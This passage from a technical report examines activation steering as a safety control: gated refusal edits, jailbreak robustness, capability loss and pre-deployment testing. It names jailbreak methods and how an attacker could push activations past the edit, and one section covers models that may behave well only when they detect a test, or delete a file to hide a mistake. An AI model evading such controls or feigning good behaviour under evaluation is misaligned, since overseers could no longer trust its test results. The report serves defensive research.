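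Sheng and colleagues measured how much of the squared length of activations from harmless test prompts lies inside the protected directions. In Llama, the share was between 0.959 and 0.993, depending on the layer. The part outside the protected directions therefore has between 8% and 20% of the activation's length, which is the square root of the remaining share. Harmless prompts may receive a smaller fraction of the refusal vector than this, because Δ may respond only weakly to that part. In the paper's plots, the steering vectors are much shorter for harmless prompts than for harmful ones.

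The choice of 60% is a compromise between stopping jailbreaks and preserving accuracy on GSM8K. Treating 10% of directions as the null space keeps accuracy at 81% but stops only 82% of jailbreaks. Treating 99% as the null space stops almost all of them, but it leaves only about 41 protected directions, and accuracy falls to 33%.

More harmless data also helps, although it makes an exact null space harder to find. A thousand prompts can occupy at most 1,000 dimensions, so Δ could give exactly zero on all of them and still steer new harmless prompts. When Sheng and colleagues reduced the set from 14,000 prompts to 3,000, the average of their four capability and over-refusal measures fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and it fell further with 1,000 prompts.

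### Safety and capability with AlphaSteer

Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak, each on 100 harmful questions. The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the same refusal vector to every prompt. The jailbreak figures are averages over the seven attacks. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks stopped | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
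| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 49% | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vector always on | 100% | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 93% | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 21% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, vector always on | 100% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 25% | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, vector always on | 99% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
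| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

AlphaSteer keeps nearly all the protection and barely lowers scores on the maths tests. Each maths test used only 100 questions, which makes changes of two or three points unreliable but can't explain the difference between 1% and 95%. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's open-ended answers with reference answers, the win rate fell from 50% to about 48% for each model.

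The always-on results also show why the cause of a capability loss needs checking. With the vector applied, Llama refuses nearly every safe XSTest prompt but still scores 65% on GSM8K. Qwen still answers most XSTest prompts but gets almost no arithmetic right. Some of the wrong answers may be refusals. O'Brien and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiment, but Sheng and colleagues don't count refusals separately.

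### Gating a stronger edit

Running the same edit with and without a gate would give the clearest evidence that confinement protects capabilities. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a two-part SAE edit. For each prompt, they let the model begin an unsteered answer, find the features that most support that beginning, and set them to zero as the model writes its final answer. They also strengthen a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens.

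The gate depends only on the prompt. Ding and colleagues average each prompt's SAE features over its tokens and compare the result with a pattern that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless and general ones. They apply the edit only if the cosine similarity is above a threshold. They choose the threshold to catch as many harmful prompts as possible while applying the edit to no more than a set share of the others.

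The test used 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a request to launder money through an indie film's crowdfunding campaign. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column shows unintended changes to the model's outputs outside the safety target.

| Qwen3.5 4B Base | Harmful answers | Coherent refusals | Collapsed answers | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Unintended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
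| Unsteered | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Ungated edit | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 35.1% | 26.4% |
| Gated edit | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 0.1% |

The gate recovers almost all of the five-point loss on each capability test, and harmful answers rise by less than half a point. Both steered rows use the same features and strengths, so the gate helps by keeping the edit off exam questions, not by improving its directions.

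### Gates that also change the edit

Other conditional methods also change the edit, which makes shared directions relevant again. *GAPS* (2026) uses a switch to turn steering on or off for each token, then adds two gates for each dimension of the activation. One gate indicates whether the dimension encodes the behaviour, and the other uses the current activation to indicate whether the dimension needs editing at that token. If both gates are fully open in every dimension, the method is the same as ordinary conditional steering.

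Closing a gate changes the steering vector's direction. If the vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the gate for the first number closes, it becomes (0, 0, 0.8), which is also what a developer would get by projecting out the arithmetic subspace. A useful test of *GAPS* would therefore measure capability on the inputs it steers. Keeping both the target behaviour and the capability on those inputs would be evidence against containment, but keeping the capability on unsteered inputs would not.

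Activation capping combines the condition and the edit in one number. If v is an unwanted direction of length 1 and τ is the highest value the developer allows along it, the simplest cap is

h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

If h = (2, 3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), then v·h = 2. Capping the dot product at 1.5 subtracts 0.5v from h and leaves (1.7, 3, 0.6). An activation with a dot product below 1.5 doesn't change. The same formula can enforce a minimum instead, for example to stop a chat model drifting away from a direction associated with its usual assistant character.

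Whether a cap spares arithmetic depends on where activations on arithmetic problems normally fall along v. If they stay below 1.5, the cap doesn't change them, even if the arithmetic layers read that direction. If hard problems push the activation to 3, the cap will remove part of what those layers read. Predicting the effect therefore requires measuring the spread of normal activations along v, which can't be worked out from the angle between v and an arithmetic subspace.

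### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Steering is hardest to confine when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. AlphaSteer caused three extra refusals among the 250 safe XSTest prompts in Llama, four in Qwen and seven in Gemma. These increases are small, but XSTest mostly contains short questions with an alarming word, such as "kill". Ding and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each of their disguised requests and report that the gated edit kept over-refusal close to the unsteered level. However, the two prompts in their published example are easy to tell apart, because the harmful one describes bots, prepaid cards and untraceable payments, while the harmless one asks how filmmakers "legitimately" build support.

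A refusal feature is a poor way to decide when to steer in such cases. When O'Brien and colleagues multiplied Feature 22373 by 100, refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.8%, while refusals of unsafe prompts stayed at 90.5%. The feature was probably already weakly active on harmless prompts that looked dangerous, so multiplying it strengthened the model's existing tendency to refuse them.

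A gate can also make the opposite error and miss a harmful request that looks harmless. AlphaSteer stopped 97% of the jailbreaks it was tested on in Qwen2.5 7B, even though Goyal and Daumé's two-dimensional plot for the same model puts jailbroken requests close to harmless ones. At least for those attacks, the two kinds of request must differ in directions that the plot leaves out.

### New kinds of input

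A gate can fail badly on harmless inputs unlike those used to set it. When Sheng and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' method, all three models scored 0% on both maths tests. In Llama, they found that most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the gate's threshold, so the gate steered the model towards refusing them.

This result is a reason to be careful with thresholds, but the switch alone can't explain a score of 0%. Llama still scored 65% on GSM8K when Sheng and colleagues added their own refusal vector to every problem, so even a switch that was always on would reach 0% only with a more damaging vector or setting. The 0% result also comes from a competing team's implementation and conflicts with Lee and colleagues' claim that their method preserves performance.

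AlphaSteer did much better on unfamiliar maths. When Sheng and colleagues removed all maths from the harmless prompts, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% in Llama and fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 78% in Gemma. The protected directions still contained 92% of the maths activations' squared length, down from 97%, so maths problems mostly activate directions that other prompts also activate. This is reassuring for maths problems in ordinary English, but activations from other languages or long agent tasks could fall further outside the protected directions.

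New attacks were harder to stop. FlipAttack disguises a request by flipping its characters or words, and three of its variants always succeeded against unsteered Llama. At AlphaSteer's default strength of 0.5, the model stopped between 84% and 100% of these attacks. At 0.45, it stopped between 18% and 88%. The default was therefore only just strong enough, probably because these prompts activated the harmful pattern only weakly. A developer who had chosen a slightly lower strength based on familiar attacks would have had much less protection.

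Sheng and colleagues also tried an attack that had full access to the steered model and optimised its wording for 200 steps to make the model comply. AlphaSteer stopped 95.5% of these attempts, compared with 79.5% for the always-on vector. An attacker who knew the method could also search for wording that moves the activation into the protected directions, where Δ adds nothing.

### Capability while the edit is on

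When a model is steered to refuse, a developer may not care whether it can still do arithmetic, as long as it can write a clear refusal. Steering may not preserve even that ability. When Ding and colleagues adapted O'Brien and colleagues' feature steering to Qwen3.5 4B Base, harmful answers fell from 90.3% to 65.0%, but coherent refusals also fell, from 3.7% to 2.3%, and 19.0% of answers collapsed into degenerate text. Ding and colleagues' own edit produced far more refusals and far fewer collapses, so the choice of edit still matters when steering is confined to the inputs that need it.

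Some safety scores can hide this problem. Sheng and colleagues' judge had to label every answer to a jailbreak as either a rejection or a success for the attacker. In one published example, the always-on vector made Llama answer an encoded request with garbled text. A judge with only those two labels may well count such text as a rejection, but it would be useless to someone whose harmless request triggered the edit by mistake.

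Confining steering to certain inputs helps much less when those inputs also require the capability that steering damages. Suppose a developer wants a maths tutor to stop agreeing with students' wrong answers. The inputs that need steering are maths problems, so even a perfect gate would switch the vector on when the model has to calculate. The developer would still need a direction that reduces sycophancy without damaging arithmetic.

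## When is steering a sensible safety control, and how should it be tested?

The developer of the maths tutor has to steer the model while it calculates, so her next step depends on why steering damages its arithmetic.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If random vectors of the same length lower arithmetic scores as much as her sycophancy vector does, the size of the edit is probably the cause, and she should reduce the strength. Capability losses tend to grow faster than the strength, so a modest reduction may be enough. The safe range depends on the model, so she should choose the strength by testing the exact version she plans to deploy. Yu and colleagues found that chat models tolerated steering better than their base models, perhaps because training a model to follow instructions makes its representations more redundant.

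She can also change which layers she steers. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. They compared methods at equal coherence, matching the coherence of the answers each model gave when prompted to show the same trait. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector trained for one layer reached an average trait score of 50 out of 100, while vectors trained in the same way for every layer reached 91.

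A quadratic loss could explain part of that difference. If a push of length α does damage proportional to α², four pushes of α/4 do 4 × (α/4)², or a quarter as much. This assumes the damage from each push is separate. That is only partly true, because every push stays in the residual stream and the last layers receive the total. Training a vector for every layer also gives the method more freedom. The experiment measured coherence, so the developer would still have to check arithmetic.

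If the sycophancy vector does much more damage than random ones, she should look for a different vector, for example by adding an arithmetic constraint to Li and Kasneci's constrained ablation. If every replacement that reduces sycophancy also damages arithmetic, containment becomes more likely. Steering only some inputs won't help the tutor, but fine-tuning might, because containment depends on how the current weights use a set of directions, and training can change those weights, which steering leaves fixed. A prompt might also work, because it can affect the model's behaviour through many layers and tokens without making the same change everywhere.

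### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. Each method had to make a Gemma 2 model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating reduces it more than it would an ordinary average, and a single zero makes it zero.

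The table shows results from the benchmark's layer-20 tasks. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. ReFT-r1 trains a steering vector to produce example answers and to detect the concept. The last row shows Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which they tested on the same benchmark.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
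| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Later researchers argued that SAEs had scored too low on the benchmark because the features were poorly chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the SAE score by selecting features for their effect on the model's output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to labelled posts from Stack Exchange forums and scored close to LoRA, but still below prompting. They note that the comparison can seem unfair to SAEs because the models had been trained to follow instructions. But that training is a good reason for a developer choosing a control to try a prompt first.

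Heyman and Vandeputte overtook prompting by copying it. They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it pushes hard at some tokens and barely at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally at every token. Their method learns a vector v for each layer and a rule that sets its strength from the current activation:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) v

Training sets w and b so that the steered activations match those the prompt produces. The higher scores come from expressing the concept more strongly, and the 2B model's answers also became noticeably less relevant.

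Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, language, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged eleven of them. Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt also had larger average side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating in the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 12% of the scale. Steering therefore offers stronger effects than a prompt, but with larger side effects, which *AxBench* mostly didn't measure.

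Yang and colleagues also tried the methods on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each cell in the next table shows the change from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B, first in English, then averaged over the other languages. All three ratings run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
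| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

In the last row, the effect on the concept is the same in every language, but the losses more than double outside English. A developer who checked only whether the behaviour carried over would have missed the larger losses.

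These tests all measure how well a method gets a small model to mention something, which is an odd way to evaluate a safety control. The ranking also changes with the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found prompting strongest on *AxBench*, but its own subspace method beat prompting on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion, in all three models it used.

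For refusal, the closest comparison is the multi-turn attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on Phi-3 Mini. The attack's average success rate was similar against the system prompt and against the feature clamped to 12, but the results differed by topic. With the system prompt, 8% of attempts to get malware instructions succeeded, compared with 97% for Molotov cocktail instructions. With the clamp, the rates were 40% and 45%. The judge was unreliable, so the exact numbers may be wrong, but they suggest that the two controls fail on different requests.

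Steering may be worth combining with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding steering to a prompt improved compliance with instructions about the format of an answer. In Gemma 2 9B, one of their single-layer methods raised compliance from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no change in coherence. In Mistral 7B, the same combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

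Steering is also less reliable in models that users can fine-tune. A developer who releases a model's weights can build the edit into them, as Arditi and colleagues showed for ablation. But *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that further training can undo much of the steered behaviour while leaving the edit to the weights almost intact, because the model learns to work around it. How much of the behaviour disappears depends on how strongly the new training pushes against it, so the behaviour may survive one user's fine-tuning but not another's.

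### Directions as detectors

A direction that steers badly may still be useful for detecting a concept in text. *AxBench* also tested how well each method could tell passages that contain a concept from passages that don't. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe, which is a classifier that reads activations along one learned direction, scored 0.940. The same direction scored 0.098 out of 2 as a steering vector. The difference between averages scored 0.942 for detection and 0.239 for steering.

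The developer could therefore use a harmfulness direction to flag requests without changing the activations. They could then answer a flagged request under a stricter prompt, send it to a larger classifier or return a fixed refusal. None of these controls changes the model's answers to requests that aren't flagged. *AxBench* used synthetic passages and didn't try to fool the detectors, so its scores don't show how well a harmfulness direction would detect disguised requests.

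### Persona vectors at run time and in training

Anthropic's 2025 persona vectors apply steering to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that takes a plain-language description of a trait and produces a vector, computed from the difference between average activations with and without the trait. A developer can track activations along this vector to monitor the model's character, or subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

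At run time, the ordinary version of these vectors strengthens the trait only a little before answers deteriorate. Heyman and Vandeputte used the original code to compare steering with prompting at equal coherence. The average trait score was 29 with steering and 92 with prompting in Llama 3.2 3B, 30 and 96 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 35 and 72 in Qwen2.5 7B. These experiments strengthened bad traits, and suppressing them may damage answers less. The experiments also measured coherence rather than capability, and capability can fall while the text still reads well.

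A developer can instead use steering during training. Suppose she has useful fine-tuning data that also tend to make the model sycophantic. She can add the sycophancy vector while the model trains. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less toward it. She then removes the vector, so the deployed model runs without steering.

This removes the need to steer at run time, but it may still do some damage. The model has learned its task from altered activations, and it may do the task less well once the vector is gone. To compare the two approaches fairly, the developer would train one model with the vector and another without it, then steer the second away from sycophancy until both were equally sycophantic. Their capability scores would then show which approach does less damage.

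### The cost of steering every request

Steering every request reduces capability on all harmless traffic. Clamping the refusal feature to 10 lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by 10.2 points. If a developer steered only 5% of harmless requests, chosen at random, the average loss would be about 0.5 points, but the steered requests would still suffer the full 10.2-point loss. A gate that selects which requests to steer would make its mistakes mostly on harmless questions about medicines, weapons in history or computer security, so the people who ask them would get a worse model every time.

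To compare the safety gain with the capability loss, suppose the model receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. Suppose also that steering affects the harmless requests as it affected MMLU questions, and the harmful ones as it affected unsafe WildGuard prompts. The gated rows assume that the gate catches every harmful request.

| Where the edit applies | Extra wrong answers | Extra harmful requests refused | Wrong answers per extra refusal |
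|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, clamp at 10 | 101,800 | 323 | 315 |
| 5% of harmless requests, clamp at 10 | 5,090 | 323 | 16 |
| 5% of harmless requests, clamp at 12 | 16,410 | 377 | 44 |

The average in the last row doesn't show how much damage the stronger setting adds. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 stops only 54 more harmful requests and produces 11,320 more wrong answers, or about 210 for each extra refusal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm prevented. Preventing one set of instructions for a dangerous weapon could justify many wrong answers about geography, but preventing one insult would not. Real traffic also differs from MMLU, and the table leaves out over-refusal.

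Whether to steer a flagged request or block it depends on over-refusal. Blocking stops every request the gate catches, whether harmful or harmless. Clamped to 10, the model still answered more than half of the safe WildGuard prompts, though perhaps less well. With the system prompt, it answered more than four in five, but it also answered more of the unsafe ones. It might be sensible to block requests when the classifier is nearly certain and use a prompt or steering when it isn't. Conditional methods such as *FineSteer* (2026), which also adjusts the vector to the request, are suited to those less certain cases.

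### Steering a model in order to test it

Evaluators can also steer a model temporarily, in a safety test that no user sees. A model may behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested. To check for this, evaluators can look for a direction that separates obvious tests from realistic tasks, suppress it, and run the test again.

Capability loss doesn't harm users here, but it can make the result misleading. Suppose the steered model deletes a file that its instructions told it to keep. It may have stopped faking good behaviour for the evaluators, or it may have lost track of the instruction. Conversely, a model that behaves well under steering may have become too confused to carry out a complicated deception.

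Steering with random vectors helps separate these explanations. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of unsteered runs and 12% of steered ones. If random vectors of the same length produce misbehaviour in 9% of runs, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model, and only three percentage points could come from the chosen direction.

Even those three points may have little to do with awareness of the test. Tests tend to be shorter and more artificial than real tasks, so the vector may have picked up those differences too. Steering may also have weakened refusal directly, as happened when Goyal and Daumé steered against over-refusal and made models easier to jailbreak. Evaluators should therefore also steer with a vector built from an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal tasks.

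They also need a harmless task that requires the same skills. In the file example, they could ask the steered model to tidy a folder while keeping one named file, with nothing to gain from deleting it. If the model deletes the file there too, the original result probably reflects impairment. If it deletes the file only when doing so would hide a mistake, the case for a concealed tendency is much stronger.

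### A test before deployment

A developer who wants to put a steered model into use could test it in seven steps:

1. Measure the steering strength relative to the average length of an activation at that layer. Choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and keep them fixed for the rest of the test, as Raj did.
2. Steer with random vectors of the same length, and score them on capability as well as behaviour.
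3. Include capabilities that played no part in choosing the setting, especially tasks with long written working.
4. Collect free-form answers, and look for refusals, unreadable text and answers that never end.
5. Test other safety behaviours, including over-refusal, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks, in every language the product supports.
6. Estimate the subspace that a damaged capability uses, split the vector into the parts inside and outside it, and score each part on both behaviour and capability.
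7. Compare the result with a prompt that produces the same amount of the behaviour.

The seventh step guards against using steering where a sentence of instructions would have solved the problem with less damage to capabilities. A target's description is a poor guide to how much damage steering towards it will do. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, steering Llama 8B towards an "educational" style cut its MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing.

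The number of questions determines the smallest loss the test can detect. If steering switches 5% of the model's answers between right and wrong, the test needs about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-percentage-point drop in accuracy. If steering switches 20% of them, the test needs about 15,700.

The number of random vectors matters in a similar way. If none of B random vectors does as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the lowest the comparison can give. That minimum is about 0.048 with 20 vectors, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) wanted a p-value of 0.01 against each of three kinds of control vector, after correcting for the three comparisons. This was impossible with their first 100 vectors of each kind, and they later used 320.

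Luo and colleagues studied a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Like Raj's third kind of control, their control vectors disturbed unrelated predictions as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence on neutral prompts. For small edits, the change in a behaviour score s is then roughly

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where κ is the allowed divergence, ∇s is the slope of the behaviour score, and vᵀFv measures how much a push along v disturbs the predictions. With κ fixed, a vector does better only by changing the behaviour more for the same disturbance.

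In capability tests, comparing the steering vector with random vectors of equal length shows whether it does unusual damage for its size. Comparing it with vectors that disturb neutral text by the same amount shows whether it harms arithmetic more than that general disturbance would predict. A larger drop in GSM8K scores than under both kinds of control would be better evidence of functional overlap with arithmetic than either comparison alone. Luo and colleagues compared behaviour scores but did not run such a capability test.

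Their results also show why we shouldn't assume that an experimental control has no effect. Random vectors produced on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect on sycophancy, and vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one produced 73%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer and combine different kinds of control. But they suggest that a developer has many other directions to try before concluding that a behaviour and a capability are inseparable.

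Swapped-label vectors are a particularly awkward control because they can still be similar to the real vector. In the toy example, swapping the answers in the second pair changes the average to (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), which still has a cosine of 0.42 with v. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of Luo and colleagues' swapped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had cosines above 0.8. This explains why the swapped vectors, as a group, came closer to matching the real one than the other controls did. A developer who uses them should report the cosines, which she can calculate without running the model again.

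Steering can also improve a behaviour score for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who was wrong about the fact and one from a user who was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four cases, steering against sycophancy raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models more contrary rather than more truthful. The maths tutor would then tell students that their correct answers were wrong, but a test that included only mistaken students would still count the steering as a success.

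The language models that grade free-form answers need checking as well. Luo and colleagues had three people rate a sample of answers and compared their ratings with those of a Gemma model. The model scored 0.562 for accuracy across the categories, below the minimum of 0.80 they had set. On the human ratings, steering helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users without making its answers to other users worse. Qwen3-14B had improved most clearly when the researchers scored fixed answers, but it corrected mistaken users hardly more often with steering than without it.
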